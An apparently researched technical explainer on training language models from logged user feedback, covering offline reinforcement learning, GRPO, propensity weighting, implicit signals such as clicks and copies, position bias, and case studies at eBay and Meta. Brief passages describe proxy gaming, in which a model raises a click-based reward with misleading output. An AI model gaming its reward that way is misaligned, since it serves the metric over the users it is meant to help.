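# Training language models on logged data: offline reinforcement learning, replay buffers and implicit user feedback

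## Learning from records instead of fresh trials

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, a scoring rule gives the output a number, and an optimiser adjusts the system to make high-scoring outputs more probable. Developers apply it to a language model after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and then to answer instructions by imitating worked examples (supervised fine-tuning). Reinforcement learning then makes some of the answers the model can already write more frequent and others rarer.

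In reinforcement learning, the model normally writes new answers throughout training, and each one needs a score. The logs of a deployed model, however, already contain many answers that people reacted to by clicking a link, accepting a suggested line of code, asking for another attempt or leaving. These reactions are called implicit feedback because people didn't give them as ratings. Offline reinforcement learning is the attempt to improve a model using a fixed record of prompts, responses and rewards, without testing any new responses.

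In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert gives one reason to use records of user behaviour. Training from human ratings assumes that what labellers prefer in a controlled setting matches what users want later, and nobody knows how far that holds. Signals such as regenerating an answer, closing the tab or typing an angry message at least come from the users themselves. Lambert also warns that a more specific reward of this kind can make training unstable.

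### From a reward to a changed model

A policy, written π(y | x), is the model seen as a rule that gives each possible response y a probability, given a prompt x. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A rollout is one complete response generated for training. Each rollout has a numerical reward r(x, y), which may come from a program that checks a mathematical answer, a user's reaction, or a reward model (a second model trained to predict the reward of a response).

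Training a chat model is usually simpler than training a robot or a game-playing system, where each action changes the situation for the next one and rewards can arrive along the way. Lambert describes one prompt and one response as a whole episode with a single reward, a structure known as a bandit problem. A single log entry with a prompt, response and reward is therefore a complete training example. This simplification doesn't hold in long conversations, where a reply affects what the user writes next, or for agents that take many steps with tools, where a rollout is the whole sequence of steps.

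Policy-gradient methods turn rewards into changes of the model's parameters θ with one formula:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\,A(x,y)\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

J is the expected reward. Moving the parameters in the direction ∇ log π makes response y more probable. The advantage A measures how much better y scored than a baseline such as the average reward. A positive advantage raises the probability of y, a negative one lowers it, and zero has no effect. In practice, the optimiser averages the product of A and ∇ log π over a batch of rollouts, takes a small step and repeats.

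Subtracting a baseline makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its average. For any baseline b that does not depend on the response, the contribution to the average is b times the sum over all responses of π ∇ log π. Since π ∇ log π equals ∇π, that sum is the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1, so the contribution is zero. This proof holds only if the policy that wrote the responses is the same as the policy being trained. Lambert shows that when the responses come from a different policy, as they do with logged data, a leftover term can appear that moves the parameters in the same direction whichever token the model sampled.

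### The penalty for moving away

Raw expected reward is rarely the whole objective. The standard form is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

that is, expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses that the new policy writes. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the new one comes to favour responses that the reference would rarely have given. A large β keeps the trained model close to its starting point; a small β lets it go further for the sake of reward.

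The KL penalty exists because rewards are imperfect. The chapter on regularisation in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says that when optimisation goes wrong, models produce repeated text, sudden changes of language, and readable mathematical reasoning with wildly wrong answers. It describes the penalty as the most popular safeguard as of 2026. Lambert reports that many recipes for training on mathematics and code omit the penalty. That is weak grounds for dropping it when the reward is a click, because a program that compares a final answer with the right one probably leaves less room for exploitation than a count of user reactions does.

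### How GRPO computes an advantage

The advantage needs a baseline, and methods differ mainly in where they get it. PPO (proximal policy optimization), the older standard, trains an extra network to predict the reward at each token. That network is typically about as large as the policy, so it costs a good deal of memory and computation. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without it. The policy writes a group of G responses to the same prompt, each response gets a reward, and the group supplies the baseline:

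$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token of response i then has the same advantage. Suppose two of eight responses to a mathematics problem are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the prompt contributes nothing to the update, apart from any KL penalty.

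The quality of the estimate therefore depends on the size of the group and on how much its rewards vary. *OR Else* (2026) adds that it also depends on the convention for the standard deviation, since dividing by G − 1 instead of G lowers the +1.73 above to 1.62. Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation at all. With the division, one correct response among 64 gets an advantage of 7.9, while a correct response in a group that is half right gets 1.0. Without it, they get 0.98 and 0.5. Lambert presents this as a trade-off. The division gives extra weight to prompts on which almost every response is right or almost every response is wrong, but a lone success on a hard prompt may be just what the model should learn from. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) subtract the mean but do not divide by the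 standard deviation. Anyone who applies GRPO to clicks has to make the same choice, because clicks are usually rare.

Logs pose a more basic problem for GRPO, which compares several responses to the same prompt. A chat user typically sees only one reply, to a prompt that no other user has worded the same way. The operator can generate more replies later, but no user has reacted to them.

### On-policy, off-policy and offline

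On-policy data are responses written by the current version of the model being trained. Off-policy data come from another model or an earlier version of the same one. When the responses come from a deployed service, the logging policy is the model version that wrote them, together with its decoding settings.

"Offline" is a narrower term than "off-policy". Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three arrangements:

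- In online learning, the current policy collects data, an update follows, and the updated policy collects the next data.
- In classic off-policy learning, each new policy also collects data, but everything goes into a store (a replay buffer) from which later updates draw, so the training data come from many past versions.
- In offline learning, somebody collects the data once, with a policy that may not even be known, and the data stay as they are until training ends.

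Some older papers call the offline arrangement "batch" or "fully off-policy" reinforcement learning.

For language models, the boundary between online and offline training is gradual. Lanchantin and colleagues describe it by the number of updates between synchronizations, when the copy of the model that writes responses receives the latest parameters. Training is online if the copy is synchronized after every update, and offline if it is never synchronized after the start. They also test intervals of 5, 10 and 100 updates, which lie in between. A sample's staleness is the number of updates between the model that wrote it and the model now training on it.

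Almost no large training run is strictly on-policy. Lambert notes that PPO-style methods commonly take one to four steps on each batch of rollouts, and from the second step on, the batch comes from a slightly outdated policy. To correct for this, the methods apply an importance weight to each response, which is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Other methods, such as DPO (direct preference optimization), were designed for fixed data. DPO trains on pairs of better and worse responses.

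*DeepSeekMath* compares two ways of fine-tuning a model with 1.3 billion parameters on its own correct solutions to math problems. One used solutions sampled from the initial model only, and the other used solutions sampled from the current model. They did about equally well early in training, but later the one with current samples did clearly better on both benchmarks. The researchers' explanation is that the two sources of data are almost identical at first and then diverge. If that is right, logged data is most useful early in training and becomes less useful as the new model moves further from the one that produced it. The test used math problems with a reliable checker, so it is weak evidence about the size of the effect with user reactions.

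### What a record can save

"Data-efficient" can mean saving the computing time needed to generate rollouts. Reasoning models may write 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens per answer, and Lambert describes generation as the stronger bottleneck in training them, with much of the hardware idle while the slowest answer in a batch finishes. Storing and reusing rollouts allows more updates from the same generation time.

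Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) measured the benefit of such reuse in *RLEP*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for 400 steps, had it write 64 answers per question and stored the correct ones. Then they restarted from the original model, adding two stored answers to the 16 fresh ones for each question. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, the second run reached the first run's best accuracy at step 135 instead of step 380. The stored answers added less than 5 seconds to a step of roughly 160 seconds. This saved about eleven hours, not counting the 400 steps that produced the stored answers, so the method saves time only for a team that already has the earlier run.

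Reactions from real users are also scarce, and more hardware does not increase the supply. The DeepSeekMath run drew 64 responses per question from a set of about 144,000 questions, so a single pass would need some 9.2 million scored responses. A reward model can score that many, but users cannot, and most of the responses would come from a half-trained model that nobody would want to put in front of customers. Levine and colleagues argued in 2020 that, for dialogue systems, trials with live people may be prohibitively expensive at the scale training needs, while recording conversations already taking place is cheap.

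A record can be reused for both purposes, but some records are safer to reuse than others. A checker will give a stored solution the same reward if it is run again later. A stored click records one person's response to one reply in one setting, so it is at best indirect evidence about a reply that no user has seen.

### A log of three replies

For example, in a small invented log, a service receives the same prompt 1,000 times, and its model answers each time with one of three replies, A, B or C. The reward is 1 if the user clicks and 0 otherwise. A reply's click-through rate (CTR) is its clicks divided by its displays, and its propensity is the probability that the logging policy shows it.

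| Reply | Displays | Clicks | CTR | Propensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 80 | 10% | 0.80 |
| B | 180 | 27 | 15% | 0.18 |
| C | 20 | 4 | 20% | 0.02 |
| All | 1,000 | 111 | 11.1% | 1.00 |

The logging policy earned 0.111 clicks per display. Suppose a toy policy has one adjustable score per reply, starts with the logging policy's probabilities, and uses the average reward as its baseline. The first policy-gradient step changes each score in proportion to the reply's clicks minus the clicks it would have had at the average rate. That difference is 80 − 88.8 = −8.8 for A, 27 − 19.98 = +7.0 for B, and 4 − 2.22 = +1.8 for C. The step raises B's score about four times as much as C's, although C has the higher CTR, because the log contains nine times as many displays of B. After this step the policy differs from the one that produced the log, so all 1,000 rows are off-policy.

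The policy that maximises the KL-regularised objective can be computed directly. With the logging policy as reference, it gives each reply a probability proportional to its propensity times e^(r/β), where r is the reply's CTR. At β = 0.04, the probabilities are 47.8% for A, 37.6% for B and 14.6% for C, and the predicted CTR is 13.3%. At β = 0.01, C's probability is 94.1%, and the predicted CTR rises to 19.7%. Nearly all of that improvement depends on four clicks on C. If one of those four users had not clicked, C's CTR would have been 15%, the same as B's, and the same calculation would have given C a probability below 10%.

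Developers work in a fixed order: they choose and record the signals, turn them into a reward, train on the fixed record, decide how much fresh data to add, reuse old rollouts through a replay buffer, and test the new model before and after release. This can fail through distribution shift, when the trained model produces responses or meets situations for which the record has little or no evidence. It can also fail through proxy gaming, when the model raises the measured reward in ways that don't help the user or that harm them.

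## Which user signals to record

The log of three replies recorded only clicks. Search engines and recommendation systems have long trained on clicks, but a chat reply often contains nothing to click on. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, note that people seldom open the links a chat model gives them, and cite an estimate that only 1–3% of users press thumbs up or thumbs down. Operators therefore have to look at what else users do with a response.

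| Signal | What it measures | How often it occurs | Delay | What else can cause it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click | Interest in what a link seems to offer | Often in search, rarely in chat | Seconds | A high position, a misleading title, an answer that left the question open |
| Accepted or rejected suggestion | Whether the user wanted the text at that moment | Every suggestion shown | Seconds | Accepting in order to rewrite; rejecting because already typing |
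| Copying | Intention to use the text elsewhere | Depends heavily on the task | Seconds to minutes | Copying to check the text, or to complain about it |
| Edits that persist | How much of the text the user keeps | Wherever the service can see the document later | Minutes to days | Nobody revisited the text; the project changed |
| Regeneration | Wish for a different answer | Only where there is a button for it | Seconds to minutes | Curiosity, wanting several options, a technical fault |
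| Reading time | Attention | Every displayed response | Seconds to minutes | Length, difficulty, an idle tab |
| Follow-up message | What the user wants next, sometimes a complaint | Every conversation that continues | Seconds to days | A new topic, or interest aroused by a good answer |
| Return visit | Continued use of the whole service | At most once per user per period | Days to weeks | Habit, an employer's choice of tool |
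| Thumbs up or down | The user's stated verdict | 1–3% of users | Seconds | Strong feelings about the topic, a slip of the finger |

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is explicit feedback, but it is usually recorded in the same log as the other signals. Of these signals, only follow-up messages let users explain what was wrong, although *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports mixed results from training on that content.

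A signal that arrives within seconds clearly belongs to one response, but it may reflect only a first impression. A return visit is probably a better measure of whether the service is worth using. But if a user read 60 replies last week and came back today, that return is a single observation for all 60, and it doesn't show which replies helped.

Code editors provide the densest signal. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (RLinf, 2025) describes how the team behind RLinf, a reinforcement learning framework, modified a code-completion plugin to record whether programmers accept its suggestions. Pressing Tab counts as acceptance, while making any other edit or going ten seconds without pressing Tab counts as rejection. Every suggestion therefore gets a label within ten seconds. RLinf reports that Cursor, a commercial code editor that trains on such reactions, handles over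 400 million requests a day. The rule can't distinguish a programmer who thinks for more than ten seconds from one who finds the suggestion wrong, so it records both as rejections.

Acceptance also says little about what happens next. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company first tuned its coding assistant, Copilot, for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It now also counts the accepted characters that stay in the code. Suppose programmers accept 40 of one model's 100 suggestions, at 10 characters each, and keep them all. They accept 25 of another model's 100, at 60 characters each, and later keep 40 of those 60. The first model has the higher acceptance rate, but it leaves 400 characters in the code and the second leaves 1,000. (Counting retained characters has its own bias, towards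 long suggestions.)

### Silence, and the people who break it

Most responses get no click, copy, thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A user can read a good answer, learn what they wanted and leave, so a response without these signals isn't necessarily a failure.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, separate two things that a log merges: whether the user was satisfied, and whether the user was disposed to act at all. They treat a copy as happening only when both are true. A missing copy can then come from three kinds of user: satisfied but passive, dissatisfied but ready to copy something better, or dissatisfied and passive. If p is the probability of satisfaction, t is the probability that the user is disposed to act, and the two are independent for a given prompt and response, then

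$$P(\text{satisfied} \mid \text{no copy}) = \frac{p\,(1-t)}{1-p\,t}$$

Suppose users are satisfied with 70% of factual answers and 70% of conversational responses, and copy only responses that satisfy them. If they copy 60% of the satisfactory factual answers but only 5% of the satisfactory conversational responses, they copy 42% of all factual answers and 3.5% of all conversational responses. Among the responses they don't copy, 48% of the factual ones and 69% of the conversational ones are satisfactory. A reward model trained to treat uncopied responses as disliked would wrongly learn to score conversational responses lower than factual ones.

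Wang and colleagues measured the effect of this mistake on three public datasets with known ratings, replacing the ratings with simulated copying. Reward models that treated silence as a negative explained 12%, 15% and 55% of the variance in the true ratings. Models that separately estimated users' satisfaction and their tendency to act explained 31%, 52% and 79%. The gap was widest when few satisfied users reacted, as is usual in chat. The simulation assumed that only satisfied users copy, so it left out misclicks and people who copy an answer to mock it.

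No such method can separate p from t using the log alone. The log gives only the copy rate, p × t, and a rate of 3.5% fits p = 0.7 with t = 0.05 just as well as p = 0.035 with t = 1. Separating them requires something from outside the log, such as an assumption about how t varies between tasks or a short survey of randomly chosen users. Surveys need to be infrequent, since Chang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that frequent requests for ratings can lower satisfaction.

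Differences between people cause a similar error. Suppose 800 of 1,000 users are satisfied and 1% of those press thumbs up, while 6% of the 200 dissatisfied users press thumbs down. The log then has 8 positive ratings and 12 negative ones, which gives an approval rate of 40%, although 80% of users are satisfied. With ten times as many users, the counts would be 80 and 120, and the approval rate would still be 40%. People who rate may also differ from those who don't in their language, their expertise or the kind of work they bring, and a model trained on their ratings will move towards their tastes.

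### Mouse and eye movements

People move the mouse whether or not they decide to give feedback, so mouse movement could in principle provide a signal when they give none. Chang and colleagues tested this with IFLLM, a dataset of 1,336 multi-turn interactions from 59 workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. Each worker picked Wikipedia topics, asked a chat model at least three questions about each, and spent at least 90 seconds on the conversation. Workers saw one answer at a time for some topics and two answers from different models side by side for others. About ten times a second, the website recorded the mouse position and used the worker's webcam to estimate where they were looking. Before asking the next question, workers had to rate each answer and, when shown two, say which they preferred.

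The researchers then used a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, to try to predict those preferences on 695 side-by-side comparisons. Its inputs included the lengths of the query and the answers, how long the worker's eyes and mouse stayed on each answer, and how far down each answer the worker read.

| Predictor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| Trained text model (ModernBERT base) | 55.5% |
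| Random forest, all features | 60.7% |
| Random forest, best 50 features | 64.2% |
| The same without gaze | 62.7% |
| The same without mouse | 60.9% |

The main result, a rise from 55% to 64%, is somewhat inflated because Chang and colleagues picked the best 50 features by training on all the data, including the comparisons they later used to test the forest. The 60.7% figure avoids that problem. It amounts to about 422 correct predictions out of 695, against 386 for the text model, so the cleaner estimate of what behaviour adds is based on a difference of about 36 comparisons.

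Just 27 workers completed 80% of the tasks that produced those comparisons. If the same worker's comparisons were in both the training and test sets, the forest could learn that person's habits and score better than it would on someone new. Reading habits varied a lot. Some workers read steadily to the end, others doubled back, and a few barely read the answer. The mouse followed the eyes closely only on longer answers, where people had to scroll.

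The study is decent evidence that behaviour contains some information about preference that the text lacks, at least among paid workers comparing two answers. The sample is too small and concentrated to estimate how much an ordinary chat service would gain. Chat users normally see one answer, and on single answers the forest explained only about 5% of the variance in the workers' ratings.

Chang and colleagues also used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models with a variant of DPO, and GPT-4.1 mini scored the results from 1 to 10. Compared with the same models before this training, the average score rose by 0.12 with predictions from text alone, by 0.35 with predictions from text and mouse data, and by 0.19 when gaze data was added. The forest that used gaze data was more accurate than the one that used only text and mouse data but produced a smaller gain, which Chang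 and colleagues attribute to overfitting on noisy gaze data. Training on the workers' own stated preferences raised the score by 0.11, but those runs used ordinary DPO, which doesn't account for how confident each label is, so the comparison doesn't show that mouse data works better than stated preferences.

The forest needs a user's movements as input, so it can label answers that people have already read but can't score a new answer during training.

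### What each record has to contain

A reaction is of little use if nobody can reconstruct what the user was reacting to. Each record needs:

- The full prompt and context, meaning the system instructions, earlier turns, retrieved documents and tool results. Without them, the developer can't recompute the probability of the response, and training will reward it in the wrong situations. GitHub's list of what it may collect from individual Copilot users includes the code around the cursor, file names, repository structure and navigation patterns.
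- The response, stored as the exact tokens the model sampled. The same visible text can correspond to different token sequences with different probabilities.
- The model version and decoding settings. Otherwise nobody can say which policy wrote the response, or how stale it is.
- The propensity, discussed below.
- The alternatives shown. A choice between two answers yields a training pair for DPO, while a click on one answer with no record of the other yields no comparison. RLinf had to give up GRPO for its code-completion system because each request produced one suggestion and one reaction.
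- The position on screen. Users click more on what they see first, and without the position nobody can separate that habit from the quality of the response.
- Failed and undisplayed outputs, with the reason. These are timeouts, responses that a filter blocked, and suggestions that arrived after the programmer had typed on.

The propensity lets a developer estimate how a different policy would have done on the same traffic. If p_i is the propensity of the response in row i and r_i is its reward, the estimate for a new policy π over n rows is

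$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x_i)}{p_i}\; r_i$$

In the log of three replies, a policy that showed A, B and C equally often would have importance weights of 0.42, 1.85 and 16.7. The 80, 27 and 4 clicks then count as 33, 50 and 67, which gives a CTR of 15%. This equals the average of the three replies' rates, as it should. If the log lacked propensities, one could recover them here by counting displays, because the same prompt came up 1,000 times. That method seldom works for chat logs, since chat prompts hardly ever repeat.

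An engineer can recompute a propensity later from the exact model, context and settings, but leaving out one setting can cause a large error. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2. At a temperature of 0.5, a decoding setting that sharpens the choice, the service samples the second token with a probability of about 0.06. An engineer who leaves out the temperature would use 0.2, which is more than three times too high, and such errors multiply over a long response. If a second model picks which of several candidates to show the user, the propensity has to include that choice too.

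If the service had chosen deterministically, always showing its most probable reply, all 1,000 displays would have gone to A. The log would show a CTR of about 10% for A and contain nothing about B or C, whose propensities would be zero. Learning about B and C requires some randomness in which replies users see, however much traffic the service logs.

Developers can easily leave failures out of the log because a failed output has no user reaction to store. Suppose a model times out on 30 of 100 requests and satisfies 60 of the remaining 70 users. A log of displayed responses gives a success rate of 86% instead of the true 60%, and training on that log does nothing to discourage timeouts. Withholding suggestions has a similar effect on acceptance rates. Devin's *The Golden Metrics*, a blog post from a competing vendor, puts Copilot's acceptance rate at 30% and objects that Copilot attempts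 fewer suggestions. Despite the vendor's interest in the comparison, the arithmetic is right. A tool that shows only high-confidence suggestions will look more accurate per suggestion, whether or not it helps users more.

### Consent and deletion

Users also decide, within limits, which records a company may train on. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* explains that training is on by default for personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts and that users can switch it off. If someone who has opted out then rates a response thumbs up or down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. OpenAI excludes business, enterprise and education workspaces by default, so a log built under these rules underrepresents work done there. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* states that the company permanently deletes a chat within 30 days after the user deletes it, unless it has already separated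 the chat from the account or must keep it for security or legal reasons. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, likewise deletes chats from its storage within 30 days of a user's request. If the user permits training, it may keep de-identified data for up to five years. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* adds that a deleted chat won't enter future training, but that the data stay in models already trained and in runs already under way. A team that stores old rollouts for reuse therefore needs to keep the consent setting with each record. For as long as deletion is possible, it also needs to keep a key that leads back to the original conversation, so that it can find the copies a deletion request covers.

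## Turning clicks into a reward

A log records whether a user clicked, but training requires a number for how good the response was. The click-through rate (CTR) is the obvious candidate, but it also depends on where the response appeared, who saw it and how many people saw it, so a developer has to adjust for these factors before training on it. Most of the evidence on how to make these adjustments comes from search and advertising, where companies can show the same text to thousands of people.

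### Position bias

People read search results from the top, and many never reach the bottom, so a good result low on the page gets few clicks. Because of this position bias, a model trained on raw clicks partly learns to reproduce the old system's ranking.

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, correct for it by splitting a click into two events: the user looks at the result, then decides to click on it. If e_k is the probability that a user looks at position k, and c is the probability that someone who has looked will click, then

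$$\text{CTR}_k = e_k \times c \qquad\text{so}\qquad c = \frac{\text{CTR}_k}{e_k}$$

Suppose 6% of users click on a result in a position that everyone sees, and 3% click on another result in a position that only 30% see. Dividing each click rate by the share of users who see the position gives corrected rates of 6% / 1 = 6% and 3% / 0.3 = 10%. The first result's raw click rate is twice as high, but users who see the second result are more likely to click on it.

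In training, each click gets a weight of 1/e_k, so a click in the lower position counts as 3.3 clicks. A click there has probability e_k × c and contributes 1/e_k, so the average contribution is c, as intended. *To Model or to Intervene* (2019) points out that a developer can add these weights to an existing learning algorithm. The method also works when every query is different, and it doesn't require knowing whether users saw the results they didn't click on. Both properties matter for language models, whose prompts rarely repeat.

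Joachims and colleagues call e_k a propensity, but it describes the user's attention, whereas the propensity in a log of responses describes the logging policy's choice of response. Some records need corrections for both. Suppose the logging policy shows a suggestion 10% of the time, in a place where 30% of users look. A click on it then has a weight of 1/(0.1 × 0.3), or about 33, when estimating how often users would click if the service always showed that suggestion to people who look.

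Estimating e_k takes more than a click log, because the old system put the results it scored highest at the top. A low CTR in fifth place could mean that few people look there or that the results there are worse. Joachims and colleagues separate these two effects with a small experiment in which the engine, for some searches, swaps the top result with a lower one before showing the page. If the same results get a CTR of 10% at the top and 3% in fifth place, people look at fifth place 0.3 times as often as at the top. This ratio is enough, because multiplying every e_k by the same constant doesn't change which ranking is best.

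The researchers tested this on a live search engine for scientific articles, using seven days of swaps and 21 days of ordinary clicks, about 7,200 in all. The smallest estimate of e_k was about 0.12. They then mixed results from two rankers into the same lists and counted which ranker's results drew more clicks. The ranker trained on corrected clicks beat the one trained on raw clicks on 95 queries, lost on 60 and tied on 102. Against the engine's hand-tuned ranking, it won on 87 queries, lost on 48 and tied on 83. This is decent evidence, but the test was small and again measured success by clicks.

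In simulations with known relevance ratings, more data hardly helped the ranker that used raw clicks, because the bias was the same in every batch. The corrected ranker kept improving and approached the performance of one trained on the complete ratings. With little data, however, the uncorrected ranker did better. At e_k = 0.12, a single click counts as more than eight, so a few accidental clicks can dominate a small dataset. A common remedy is clipping, which replaces any e_k below a chosen threshold with the threshold. Clipping reduces noise but leaves some bias. The simulations suggest that it is safer to overestimate e_k than to underestimate it. If the true value is 0.1, an estimate of 0.2 halves the click's weight from 10 to 5, while an estimate of 0.02 raises it to 50.

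Another approach is to give the position to the model that predicts clicks. *Reinforcing Pretrained Models for Generating Attractive Text Advertisements* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2021) did this for search ads on Microsoft's Bing. Its click model takes the product page, the ad and the ad's position as inputs, and scores each new ad by predicting its click probability as if it were in first place. This avoids a separate estimate of e_k, but the model can only learn the effect of position if ads of similar quality have appeared in different positions. If the best ads always came first, the effects of quality and position couldn't be separated using the log.

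In a chat service that usually shows one answer at a time, position bias mostly affects links inside an answer, menus of suggestions and pairs of answers shown side by side. For pairs, the easiest correction is to randomize which answer goes on which side, so that each appears equally often on the left and right.

### Mistaken clicks

Users also click on things that turn out to be useless. Let r be the share of users for whom a result is relevant. Suppose a user who looks at it clicks with probability ε₊ if it is relevant and ε₋ if it isn't. The corrected click rate is then

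$$c = \varepsilon_- + (\varepsilon_+ - \varepsilon_-)\, r$$

If ε₊ is larger than ε₋ and both are the same for every result, a more relevant result always has a higher c. Mistaken clicks then shrink the differences between results without changing their order, and enough data overcomes this noise. Joachims and colleagues prove this for their method. In their simulations, it still did better than raw clicks even when about 60% of clicks were on irrelevant documents.

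The proof no longer applies when some results attract more mistaken clicks than others. Suppose an honest headline is relevant to 50% of readers, with ε₊ = 1 and ε₋ = 0.1. Its corrected click rate is 55%. If a misleading headline is relevant to only 20% of readers but half of the others also click on it, its rate is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. The misleading headline ranks higher, and more clicks would only make that wrong order look more certain. A language model can learn to write such headlines, whereas a search engine only ranks pages that other people wrote.

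### Star ratings and search queries at eBay

Asking users for their opinion is one possible way to avoid these problems. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) compared such opinions with implicit feedback on the shopping site eBay, where the system translated product titles from English into Spanish. The researchers trained a new model on the logged feedback without showing users any new translations. They describe the work as the first real-world use of logged user feedback to improve neural machine translation.

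The explicit signal was a rating of one to five stars. Users had rated 69,412 titles, some more than once, and half of the titles had an average of five stars. When three bilingual annotators rated 1,000 of the same translations, their average scores did not correlate with the users' scores (−0.05). The annotators hardly agreed with one another either. One title for a packet of bean seeds got 1 star from users and 4.66 from the annotators. Kreutzer and colleagues suggest users may have been rating the product, the picture or the purchase instead of the translation.

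The researchers measured quality with BLEU, a score for how closely a translation's wording matches a human reference.

| Training on the star-rating log | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 28.38 |
| Star ratings as rewards | 28.19 |
| The same, with the ratings shuffled at random | 28.19 |
| Imitating all logged translations | 34.47 |
| Imitating only five-star translations | 34.35 |
| Imitating a random selection of the same size | 34.16 |

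Training on five-star translations gained six points, but training on a random selection of translations (last row) did almost as well, and the differences between the three imitation runs were not statistically significant. The starting model had never been trained on product titles, so it gained from training on titles that the old system had translated, and the stars added nothing measurable. Anyone who trains on user reactions can run the same two controls, shuffled rewards and a random selection, with two extra training runs.

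The implicit signal came from searches. A shopper typed a query in Spanish, and the site translated it into English to find products, then translated the products' titles into Spanish. When the shopper clicked on a title, the site stored it with the query. The click only determined which titles entered the data. The researchers based the reward on the query, giving the new model a higher score for using the shopper's own words. If a shopper typed "candado" for a bicycle lock, a title with "candado" scored higher than one with "cerradura", another Spanish word for lock.

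This signal did help. The share of query words that appeared in the translated titles rose from 46% for the starting model to 63% after imitating all the logged translations and 68% after training on the query reward. The old system's translations had reached 65%, so the new model outperformed the data it had learned from. (The paper's text reports a gain of 12 points over the starting model, but its table shows 22.) Most of the gain again came from imitation. Compared with imitation alone, the query reward raised BLEU by only 0.13, though it also reduced the edits needed to match a human reference by about one per 100 words. Kreutzer and colleagues had to combine the query reward with imitation because otherwise the model would have learned to write titles made up only of query words.

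The query reward had three advantages over star ratings. It came from people who were trying to find something, and it identified which words in a title were right. It could also be computed for any translation the model might produce, whereas a star rating applied only to the translation the user had seen.

### How Meta trained a model on ad clicks

A reward model can extend clicks to new text in a similar way, and several groups have tried this for advertising. In *CREATER*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained an ad-writing model on randomised tests of competing texts, with a loss that favoured the text with the higher click-through rate. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest published trial, of a model called AdLlama trained at Meta. An advertiser types the text of an ad, the model suggests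 variations, and the advertiser chooses which to run.

Raw CTRs are hard to compare between ads, because a restaurant and an estate agent have different pictures, customers and typical click rates. Jiang and colleagues avoided this by using ads for which the advertiser had already written several body texts, with the same picture, title and targeting criteria. They kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters with at least 2,000 impressions (displays) each, paired texts from the same ad, and labelled the one with the higher CTR as preferred. This produced about 7 million pairs of human-written texts.

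They trained a reward model on the pairs with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into scores. If r_θ(x, y) is the score of text y for prompt x, the probability that y₁ beats y₂ is σ(r_θ(x, y₁) − r_θ(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 73%. With y_w for the text that won and y_l for the one that lost, training minimises

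$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The loss depends only on the difference between the two texts' scores, so anything that raises the CTR of both equally, such as an attractive picture, cancels out. Jiang and colleagues also tried a pointwise model, which predicts the CTR of each text separately, and found it worse at ordering similar texts.

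One weakness of the pairs is that two texts from the same ad may have reached different people at different times, because Meta's system tests an ad's texts and then favours the ones that do best. The researchers describe no correction for this. The 2,000-impression filter probably also removes many texts that the system stopped showing early.

On pairs it had not seen, Meta's reward model chose the text with the higher CTR about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The Bing click model gave a clicked ad a higher score than an unclicked one 83% of the time, but it was comparing different products in different positions, where much of the difference is easy to predict. Meta's model had to choose between two texts for the same ad.

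### How often the better text wins

Part of the reason for the 57% is that the labels themselves are unreliable. Suppose two texts have true CTRs of 3.1% and 3.3%, which is roughly the difference that Meta later reported between its old and new models. With 2,000 impressions each, the expected numbers of clicks are 62 and 66. The standard deviation of the difference is

$$\sqrt{2000\,(0.031 \times 0.969 + 0.033 \times 0.967)} \approx 11.1$$

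The expected lead of 4 clicks is only 0.36 standard deviations, so the better text has the higher observed CTR about 64% of the time, counting a tie as half. The label is wrong in roughly a third of such pairs.

| True CTRs | Impressions per text | Better text shows the higher CTR |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1% and 3.3% | 2,000 | 64% |
| 3.1% and 3.3% | 20,000 | 87% |
| 3.1% and 3.3% | 42,000 | 95% |
| 3.0% and 4.0% | 2,000 | 96% |

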